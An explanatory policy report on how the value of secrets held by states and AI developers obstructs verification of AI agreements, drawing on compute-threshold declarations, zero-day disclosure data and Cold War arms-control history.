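# Secrecy incentives as an obstacle to AI transparency and verification agreements

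## What would an AI agreement need to see, and which secrets would that touch?

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. States may want it before they accept limits on their own AI projects, and regulators or customers may want it from AI companies. Both states and companies hold information that loses value once a competitor has it, from the AI system itself to the mere fact that a new method works. Having to let others look can therefore harm even an honest party, which gives it a reason to resist disclosure rules, inspections and reports on what its systems can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the ideal scheme as one that shows actor A that actor B is following the rules while keeping both actors' most important secrets secure.

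### A duty to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) bases its account of AI arms control on a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China each declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. The aim is to give each side warning of the other's large training runs, so that both can keep developing AI with less fear of surprise.

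The AI models at issue consist largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model turns an input into an output. During training, chips repeatedly run the model on an enormous body of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. "Compute" means either the calculation that AI work takes or the chips that do it. A compute threshold is the amount of calculation above which a rule applies to a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI work as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months.

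Whether a run must be declared depends on how many operations it performs. This total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, that run would not have to be declared, but a run of the same length on 40,000 of these chips would.

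The prover is the party whose conduct is at issue and which holds the secrets, and the verifier is the party that wants the evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that both terms come from computer science, where a prover in an "interactive proof" exchanges messages with a verifier to establish a claim. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) apply the terms to states and the institutions that assess them. Under the declaration agreement, each country is both prover and verifier. The compliance claim is the exact statement to check, here "no undeclared training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations". Leakage is whatever the verifier learns beyond whether that claim is true.

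To establish that no forbidden training run took place, Baker and colleagues give the verifier two jobs. It must confirm that the prover described its declared uses of computing power accurately, and it must rule out undeclared uses, whether in unlogged hours at a known data centre or at a data centre that nobody declared. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how to do this. The verifier locates the chips, receives a register of what they did, re-runs some of the recorded jobs, and checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Because a developer can spread one training run over many sites, they think that even relatively small data centres may need watching.

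*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Satellite images can reveal a large new building and its power supply, but almost nothing about what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, the verifier needs the country's help, and giving that help can leak secrets.

Daley writes that a monitor trying to establish the size of a training run might want the chip inventory, the connections between chips, their utilisation, the network traffic and the training job itself. The monitor could use these to work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even a series of totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.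 Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that inspectors in a data centre may learn about weaknesses in the hardware and the security systems around it. For the most common model designs, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces processed, so a rival who knows the total and one of the other two figures can estimate the third.

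Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. In this case, part of the harm comes from the information the parties have agreed to exchange, because an advance declaration tells the rival that a very large run is coming. Better instruments can reduce what else a verifier learns, but they cannot make that information harmless. Daley accepts that mutual warning is attractive when neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and that a leader that does expect one has little incentive to take part.

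### Four obligations

Public disclosure makes information available to everyone, including rivals, and can't be undone. A developer might publish its test results or the amount of compute used for a model. A disclosure requirement of this kind suits information that the developer can reveal without much harm to itself, and it often yields weak evidence. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to confirm that the model a company was serving to customers was the one it had evaluated. The paper calls this "transparency without verifiability".

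Under confidential capability reporting, the prover tells a regulator, a partner or a rival what a system can do, but not the public. The closest real arrangement between rivals is the US–China dialogue on AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published in The Straits Times on 11 November, reported plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Both are narrower than a duty to report capabilities, since a government can explain how it tests models, or warn that one has gone wrong, without describing its best system. Five days later the alert channel was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

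A government also can't pass on information it doesn't have. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 article, that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both countries would need such domestic reporting requirements before a channel could work. He also expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well sensitive information is protected.

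Inspection gives particular people access to a place or a set of records for a limited time. In the simplest version that Scher and Thiergart consider, international inspectors visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Such a visit reveals far more about the building than about the computing done there. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. An inspector who wants to check a claim about compute must therefore examine logs, code or data, which are much closer to what the prover wants to protect. Chinese regulators already have this kind of access at home. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that they can inspect the training data and algorithms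 behind public-facing AI services.

Continuous monitoring keeps instruments or people in place while the work goes on. The instruments may be power meters, devices on the cables between chips, or logging functions in the chips themselves. The people may be embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed such evaluators; Zhao observes that neither US regulation nor current Chinese rules require them. The main advantage of monitoring is that it can detect a violation early. Daley stresses that detection after a developer has trained and copied a model comes too late to serve as a warning. But monitoring also leaves the verifier with a growing set of records, and the prover has to consider what better analytic tools may extract from them years later.

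### Six kinds of secret

If a model's weights are exposed, its developer immediately loses the advantage that model gave it, because a rival with enough chips can run the copy without paying for the training. A sensible agreement would not ask for a copy, but a verifier that wants to test a model must confirm that it has the right one, and this can bring its tools close to the weights. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, developers currently tend to give evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers but not see its weights, algorithms or training data.

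An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. It may fit into a few sentences, so a single conversation can reveal it. Disclosure shortens a developer's lead but doesn't end it immediately, because a rival still has to put the method to work. A rival that already owns the chips may need little time. Disclosing training data usually shortens the lead by less, since a rival needs both methods and computing power to use it. Some of that data may also be personal or secret in its own right, in which case exposing it does harm unrelated to competition.

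A system's level of capability is a secret only until release. Once the system is on sale, rivals can buy access and measure its capability themselves, so reporting it hardly affects the developer's lead. If it is reported before release, rivals learn how far behind they are, which may make them hurry and shorten the lead.

The existence and timing of a breakthrough can be worth hiding even when the method stays secret. Rivals who hear that something works can move money and staff towards it, which shortens the lead. If the holder was counting on surprise, the news ends that advantage at once. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said of sharing AI with China in general, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The same visit produced an agreement on an incident channel, so his remark is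 evidence of reluctance to share, but hardly of a refusal to tell China anything.

Military and intelligence uses of AI vary most in how much they depend on secrecy. If a rival learns of a particular intelligence operation, it can counter it, and the advantage is lost. Learning that an army plans its deliveries with AI would change very little. Harack and colleagues judge that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable, but they expect only limited success for AI-enabled weapons. A recent understanding between Trump and Xi suggests why. According to the US Treasury Secretary, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times, 20 November 2026). Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance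 (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, TechRadar). To check it directly, a verifier would have to observe how the other side makes its military decisions.

Without protective technology, the four obligations reach these secrets roughly as follows.

| Secret | Effect on the advantage if a rival learns it | Public disclosure | Confidential capability reporting | Inspection | Continuous monitoring |
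|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Ends it at once for that model | No | No | If inspectors test the model directly | If devices read chip memory or traffic |
| Algorithmic secrets | Shortens it, sometimes sharply | Only through descriptions of method | Slightly, through explanations of results | If inspectors read code | Yes, through code, traffic and patterns of use |
| Training data | Shortens it somewhat | Only through summaries | Rarely | If inspectors examine or re-run training | If the verifier records or re-runs jobs |
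| Level of capability | Hardly affects it after release; may shorten it before | Yes | Yes | If inspectors run tests | Indirectly, through the size of runs |
| Existence and timing of a breakthrough | Shortens it; ends it if surprise was the point | Yes, if the duty applies before release | Yes | Possibly | Yes, through changes in activity |
| Military or intelligence uses | From hardly any effect to an immediate end | Seldom | If the duty covers such uses | Yes, at shared sites | Yes, through workloads and patterns of use |

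By this reasoning, a developer that mainly fears theft would rather write a confidential report than let an inspector see its code. A state that relies on surprise might prefer an inspector, provided the inspector confirms a total and leaves without information about results. The word "access" is therefore too broad to describe what the parties would be negotiating.

The verifier has secrets as well. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A prover that sees the questions beforehand can also prepare its model to pass in a way that defeats the test's purpose.

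### Two motives for refusing access

A host country might refuse to show the secretariat the job behind a suspicious log entry because it fears for its algorithmic secrets, even though it has kept the agreement, or because it is hiding an undeclared run. It would give the same explanation in both cases while withholding the records that could settle the matter. A government can also have both motives at once. Harack and colleagues design verification for states that try to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around the checks. They borrow the cryptographers' term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats if it can get away with it.

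In nuclear non-proliferation, Baker and colleagues note, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation, and an AI agreement could make the refusal a breach in itself. How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends on how often honest parties refuse. In an invented example, one prover in ten is cheating, and cheats refuse access nine times in ten. If honest provers refuse only one time in twenty, then by Bayes' rule a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent. If honest provers have so much to lose that they refuse six times in ten, a refusal raises it to only about 14 per cent. In general, the more honest parties have to fear from inspection, the less suspicion a cheat attracts by refusing on the same grounds.

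A refusal to answer becomes informative when honest hosts can answer without revealing much else. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, allows states to fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country may examine the aircraft before it takes off. Daley wants an equivalent for AI, which he calls filterability. The compliance claim would have to be technically and institutionally separable from everything else at the site, and the host would have to be able to check what the verifier had collected, kept and passed on. Daley still considers it conjecture that anyone can build this for a large AI cluster against a state determined to learn more.

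## When does revealing an AI breakthrough destroy its value?

Even a filterable check may reveal that a country has made a breakthrough, and the harm depends on what rivals can do with that knowledge. Armed forces face a similar choice about whether to reveal what the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an opponent knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a technique for disabling missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw.

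Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off between political advantage and effectiveness in war. A secret capability can't influence a rival's behaviour, but a rival that learns of it may find a countermeasure. Most earlier scholars concluded that states seldom have reason to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies this for long peacetime competitions, where the choice depends partly on whether the state has another way of doing the same job (the capability's uniqueness) and on how well it expects its adversary to respond. A state benefits from revealing a capability when the news changes the rival's behaviour and the rival can't easily counter it. If the capability is irreplaceable and easy to counter, the state does better to hide it.

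### The Cold War evidence

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines. The first Soviet nuclear submarines were loud, and a network of listening devices on the seabed first detected one in July 1962, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. American leaders kept their success at tracking missile submarines secret because they feared the Soviet navy would respond by making its boats quieter. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, report that a spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and that the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

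Two other episodes differ in how easily the Soviets could have countered an American capability once it was revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command systems. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which exposed Moscow's account as false. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and changing the procedures and encryption would have cost the Soviets a great deal.

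The United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft technology worked but gave them misleading information about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. James Holmes of the US Naval War College argues from cases like this that a state can show what a weapon does while withholding the technical data (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*).

The submarine case is the strongest evidence, because the secret got out and the predicted damage followed. The other cases are weaker, since what is publicly known about CANOPY WING and the stealth deception rests partly on allegations, and Green and Long say only that revealing stealth "may have bolstered deterrence". An AI breakthrough also differs from these weapons. A navy whose submarines are being followed wants to escape, whereas a laboratory that has fallen behind mainly wants to copy, so any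 assessment of an adversary's response to an AI breakthrough has to include how fast it can reproduce the advance. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discussed this spread of technology as a risk in an exchange with Green and Long.

### What would an agreement have to offer?

Suppose that a state has an AI capability worth 10 units of advantage a month. If the state hides it, the capability stays useful for 12 months and yields 120 units. If the state reveals it, rivals copy or counter it within 3 months, so it yields 30. The state therefore loses 90 units by disclosing, and an agreement that requires disclosure must offer more than that in return. Terms that let the state withhold its method, as trade-secret exemptions do, would reduce the loss because rivals would need more than 3 months to catch up. The state may find it hard to negotiate compensation, since asking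 for 90 units suggests that it is hiding a capability of about that value.

The calculation assumes that nobody else finds out for a year. Suppose instead that, at the end of each month in which the capability is still secret, there is a probability *q* that it gets out through theft, a departing employee or independent discovery. The capability then has three months left, or fewer if the original 12 months end sooner. Hiding it gains an average of (1 − (1 − *q*)⁹)/*q* months over disclosing it immediately. Multiplying this by 10 gives the expected loss from disclosure.

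| Monthly chance that the secret gets out | Extra months gained by hiding it | Cost of disclosing it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 90 units |
| 5% | 7.4 | 74 units |
| 10% | 6.1 | 61 units |
| 20% | 4.3 | 43 units |
| 30% | 3.2 | 32 units |
| 50% | 2.0 | 20 units |

If the agreement is worth 40 units to the state, concealment stops being the better choice when *q*, the monthly chance that the secret gets out, reaches about 22 per cent. A state that trusts its own security would value concealment far more than the same agreement and would reject it. The state's estimate of *q* may matter more than anything negotiators can add to the offer, and officials who run a secret programme are likely to think it is well guarded.

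A leak can do more harm than disclosure would have, although the example so far assumed that it only brought the same loss forward. Thieves may use the capability against its owner, or the owner may lose allies for having hidden it. In a simpler version of the example, the secret either leaks at once, with probability *p*, or never leaks, and a leak does *H* units of additional harm. Hiding is then worth 120 − *p*(90 + *H*) and disclosure is still worth 30, so disclosure is the better choice when *p* exceeds 90/(90 + *H*). If the additional harm is 210 units, that threshold is 30 per cent, even with no agreement on offer.

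Governments have faced this kind of harm. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread to computers worldwide with the help of a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses both attacks to show the risks of the government's reliance on such tools.

### How long do software flaws stay hidden?

Nobody has a data set of secret AI breakthroughs, but researchers have measured how long software flaws survive. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and an exploit is a working way to use it. An intelligence agency with an exploit can break into other people's computers until somebody finds the flaw and the maker fixes it.

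The best-known figures come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which obtained data on more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that the flaws survived for 6.9 years on average and that building an exploit took a median of 22 days. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw predicted whether it would be short-lived or long-lived.

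*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) defines the collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period, and estimates it at about 5.7 per cent a year. At that rate, roughly half a per cent a month, the loss from disclosure in the worked example would still be 88 of the original 90 units, and an agency could expect to keep most of its secrets for years. However, the sample came from a private seller of exploits, who has reason to look for flaws that others will miss. A later RAND study of a different data set found that flaws in IT infrastructure had an average lifespan of about three years, longer than flaws in the other kinds of software it covered.

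A flaw's useful life is much shorter once somebody reports it to the software's maker. The survey *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. Among the flaws that were fixed, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This is close to the three months in the worked example, but the hidden life is 6.9 years rather than the example's one year. Many users install fixes late, so a flaw keeps some value after the fix is released.

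#### The government's own procedure

The United States has a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw. Zetter explains how it works in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The other agencies, some of which hack and some of which defend, have five days to say how either choice would affect them, and they vote if they cannot agree. They review every decision to withhold once a year. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw.

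The only published count of disclosed flaws is for the 2023 fiscal year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees US intelligence, reports 39 disclosures. Of these flaws, 29 were under review for the first time, and the agencies had decided in earlier years to keep the other ten secret. The appendix omits how many flaws they kept secret in 2023, so outsiders cannot use it to check the government's earlier claim that it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. It also says that the intelligence agencies do not collect information on how many of the 39 flaws the makers later fixed.

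Still, in the ten reversals, officials gave up secrets they had once thought worth keeping. One reason to disclose was that American companies and citizens often run the same faulty software, so hiding a flaw leaves them exposed too. That reason would be weaker for an AI breakthrough, because hiding a better way to train a model doesn't put the holder's own population at comparable risk. The process may therefore make governments look more willing to disclose AI breakthroughs than they would be.

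#### What AI has changed

AI systems are now finding software flaws that people missed for decades. An interview in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* discusses a 27-year-old bug that Anthropic's Mythos model found in widely used software. Mozilla used the same model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and has fixed them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier points out that the fixes permanently stop attackers from using those flaws (Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*). Microsoft's monthly update for September 2026 fixed about 972 vulnerabilities, a record. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, attributes such numbers to AI and expects them to rise further, then fall as fewer undiscovered flaws remain.

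Someone keeping a software flaw secret runs the greatest risk of others finding it when many parties search at once. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave less advanced models the source files containing flaws that AI systems had already found. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs together did, and runs spread across several models found even more because the models missed different flaws. The test was easier than real bug-hunting because the models didn't have to work out which files to search. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C, a language used for much of the world's basic software.

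Repair has not sped up to match. *SoK* found that only 5 to 26 per cent of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers led to fixes, a problem older than today's AI. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is now maintainers' capacity to review and release fixes. If AI halves the hidden life in the worked example to 6 months while the life after disclosure stays at 3 months, the value lost by disclosing falls from 90 units to 30. A holder might then prefer to disclose the flaw, or to use it before somebody else finds it. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* argues for early use, but concedes that AI may not be finding the stockpiled flaws.

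These rates can't be applied directly to AI research. Anyone with a copy of a program can search it for the same flaw, but a rival laboratory has no such object to examine when the secret is an unpublished training method, and it may not even know that the method exists.

### Why the bare news can help

Suppose a laboratory thinks that an approach has a 5 per cent chance of working, would cost 10 units to try and would bring in 100 if it succeeded. The expected return is only 5 units, so the laboratory doesn't try it. A competitor then announces that the approach works, without explaining how. If the laboratory now thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of reproducing the result, the expected return is 50 units and the project is worth starting. Managers can also use the news to decide which alternatives to drop, and a team that has heard it will keep going after early failures that would otherwise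 have ended the work.

In October 2026, a leaked video showed that Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking equipment to police, had a way around a feature that puts an unused iPhone into a more secure state after 72 hours. Schneier commented that Apple's engineers, now that they knew the flaw existed, could presumably find and fix it, and that AI is very good at such work. The CIA's 1988 assessment of stealth similarly said that knowledge of the American aircraft had possibly let the Soviets focus their research on countermeasures, although they had no working system.

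News of a breakthrough helps rivals more when it is surprising. If every leading laboratory already expects larger training runs to produce better models, news that one did will change few plans. News of an unexpected method, or of a result that most experts thought was ten years away, could redirect whole research programmes. Developers therefore lose the most by reporting the breakthroughs that a regulator or rival would most want to hear about.

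### What disclosure earns

Customers will not pay for a capability they have never heard of. Magnet's video advertised a new function to police, with an employee calling it a game changer for investigators, but it also revealed the function to Apple. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, since selling access to a model exposes its capabilities to rivals. Investors want evidence of progress before they pay for the next round of chips, and researchers who care about scientific credit prefer employers who let them publish. A company that hid its best work for a year would lose some sales, investment and researchers, so the example's figure of 10 units a month would be lower for a secret commercial product than for a secret military one.

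In 2016 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Robert Work, said of American policy, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." A state that only claims to have a secret weapon may not be believed, but proof may show the opponent how to defeat it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can also use disclosure to provoke competitors into wasting money on defences against a capability they only partly understand.

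In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined whether openness is good for people other than the developer. He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term. He worried that, in the longer term, sharing code and scientific results, and possibly information about capabilities, would narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a small lead might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good on both counts.

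Bostrom wrote before today's large language models, and his argument is conceptual rather than empirical. How much rivals' knowledge of each other raises the danger depends on how one models the race. His distinctions remain useful for anyone drafting an agreement. It could require a developer to publish its safety methods but not to report how capable its newest system is, and the two disclosures would affect the developer's lead very differently.

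In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of disclosure because readers can check a proof without knowing how it was found. OpenAI could claim credit and impress possible recruits while keeping the model's weights and training methods secret. Readers had less evidence for the results without Lean proofs, which OpenAI warned could contain errors.

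Competitors still learned from the release that a system could do this work. The release also left out much that a verifier would want to know, since correct proofs do not show how much computation the model used, how often it failed or how much help people gave it. Most importantly, the proofs establish only a minimum for the model's ability. That is enough for a developer that wants to impress customers or deter an enemy, but an agreement that limits AI capabilities depends on knowing the upper limit of what a model can do.

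## Why does the need for monitoring defeat so many arms agreements?

A state often can't confirm an upper limit on what a rival has built unless the rival allows inspections, and rivals have seldom allowed them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An arms race is expensive, so both sides would gain by agreeing to the outcome it would produce without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

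### Too little access and too much

The model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* has two states: a prover that could secretly arm, and a verifier that can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal. Under the deal, the prover stays unarmed and receives better terms in their dispute. The prover decides whether to admit monitors, and then whether to keep its word. Secret arming costs money and may fail, and if the verifier detects it, the better terms end. An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, with similar results.

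In a simplified form, which leaves out the model's discount for future gains, the prover keeps the deal when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of the attempt. R is the value of the deal to the prover and G is the value of the new weapons, both compared with having no deal. The visibility, τ, is the chance that the verifier detects arming that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. λ also appears on the left because the verifier always finds out once arming succeeds.

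Suppose that secret arming costs 5 units and has a 10 per cent chance of success, that the weapons would be worth 370 units, and that the deal is worth 50. Cheating then has an expected gain of 37 − 5 = 32 units. At 60 per cent visibility, the prover has a 64 per cent chance of losing the deal, which is an expected loss of 32 units and cancels the gain. If visibility is below 60 per cent, the prover can expect to gain more than it loses by cheating.

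Too much visibility is dangerous for the prover. Suppose the deal is worth 24 units to the verifier, and each percentage point of visibility reveals enough about the prover's defences to make an attack worth another 0.6 units. Above 40 per cent visibility, the verifier gains more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the prover won't allow more than 40. The verifier needs at least 60, so no level satisfies both. Dividing the benefits of the deal differently doesn't help in this example, because a larger share for the prover lowers the visibility needed but also leaves the verifier with less to lose by attacking.

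The same two states could agree if the numbers were different. If the weapons were worth only 280 units, 40 per cent visibility would be enough to deter cheating. If each point of visibility added only 0.4 units to the value of an attack, the prover would be safe at up to 60 per cent visibility. With both changes, any level between 40 and 60 per cent would work.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the prover could allow as much visibility as the verifier needed. They assume that successful arming becomes known immediately, since a state gains bargaining power by showing a new weapon. But a state might prefer to hide an AI breakthrough, and the verifier would then need more visibility than it would in their model.

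### Battleships, missiles and inspectors

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections, and they held down spending on large warships for over a decade. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so limits on those forces would have required inspectors.

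The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that intrusive supervision could work, but Britain refused to accept it at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and British officials feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A country that had fallen behind in AI might also refuse inspection to hide its weakness.

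In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that inspections of some of their own factories weren't in their interest either. In the early 1970s the two countries reached a similar agreement, SALT I, which relied on spy satellites instead of inspections. The satellites could count launch silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

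The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study American stealth and radar technology. The final treaty let inspectors monitor only one missile factory on each side, and it ended all inspections after a set period. At the Soviet factory, an X-ray device measured part of each departing missile, which was enough to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without opening the container. Soviet leaders had also come to fear inspections less, because they concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own disorganisation, and that exposing this would embarrass the generals but hardly help an enemy.

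These cases suggest that the trade-off between transparency and security is an obstacle to arms agreements, though not always the decisive one. The Soviet Union also opposed the 1964 freeze because it would have locked in an American lead. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look unreasonable. Few records of internal Soviet discussions are available. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including the one over Iraq's weapons, account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending safer monitoring would have prevented.

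### Which technologies are hardest to limit?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate 24 weapons technologies on two scales to explain why some are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and if integration is also high, they see many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no effective verification.

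Space technology had moved into the dead zone by the late 1970s. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Plants that make nuclear fuel are also hard to classify as civilian or military, since they can make material for bombs. But inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, and many states have accepted inspections.

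Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in Soviet missiles, which by the early 1970s no longer looked like space-launch rockets or shared their launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the success of an AI agreement may depend less on better sensors than on whether the prohibited work looks different from ordinary work.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because the difference between a military and a civilian system would lie deep in its code. This forecast goes beyond their data, because they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They were also thinking mainly of the AI systems that armies use, whereas an agreement on training would apply to data centres and research teams.

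A large AI data centre is easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell what work is being done inside. Prohibited and permitted training runs use the same chips, and an operator can switch from one to the other by loading different software. Daley places such centres "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology, and notes that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A limit on the number of chips at a site would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on what the chips compute.

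A small research team is close to the worst case on both scales. Its office looks like any other software office, its members can switch from permitted to prohibited work in an afternoon, and a method they discover may improve every model their employer builds. An inspector would have to read their notes and code, which contain the secret the employer wants to protect.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell prohibited from permitted use? | How widely is it used? | Result or likely result |
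|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel production | With difficulty | Narrowly | Intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | With difficulty | Widely | No agreement |
| Large AI data centre | The site, yes; its workload, with difficulty | Widely, unless it does only one kind of work | Limits on size look easier than limits on use |
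| Small AI research team | Hardly at all | Its methods may spread widely | Very poor prospects |

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The Soviets regarded compulsory visits as espionage, and according to an American government paper from that year, they mainly feared that inspectors would collect information about targets, as Coe and Vaynman report. The treaty that the two countries signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

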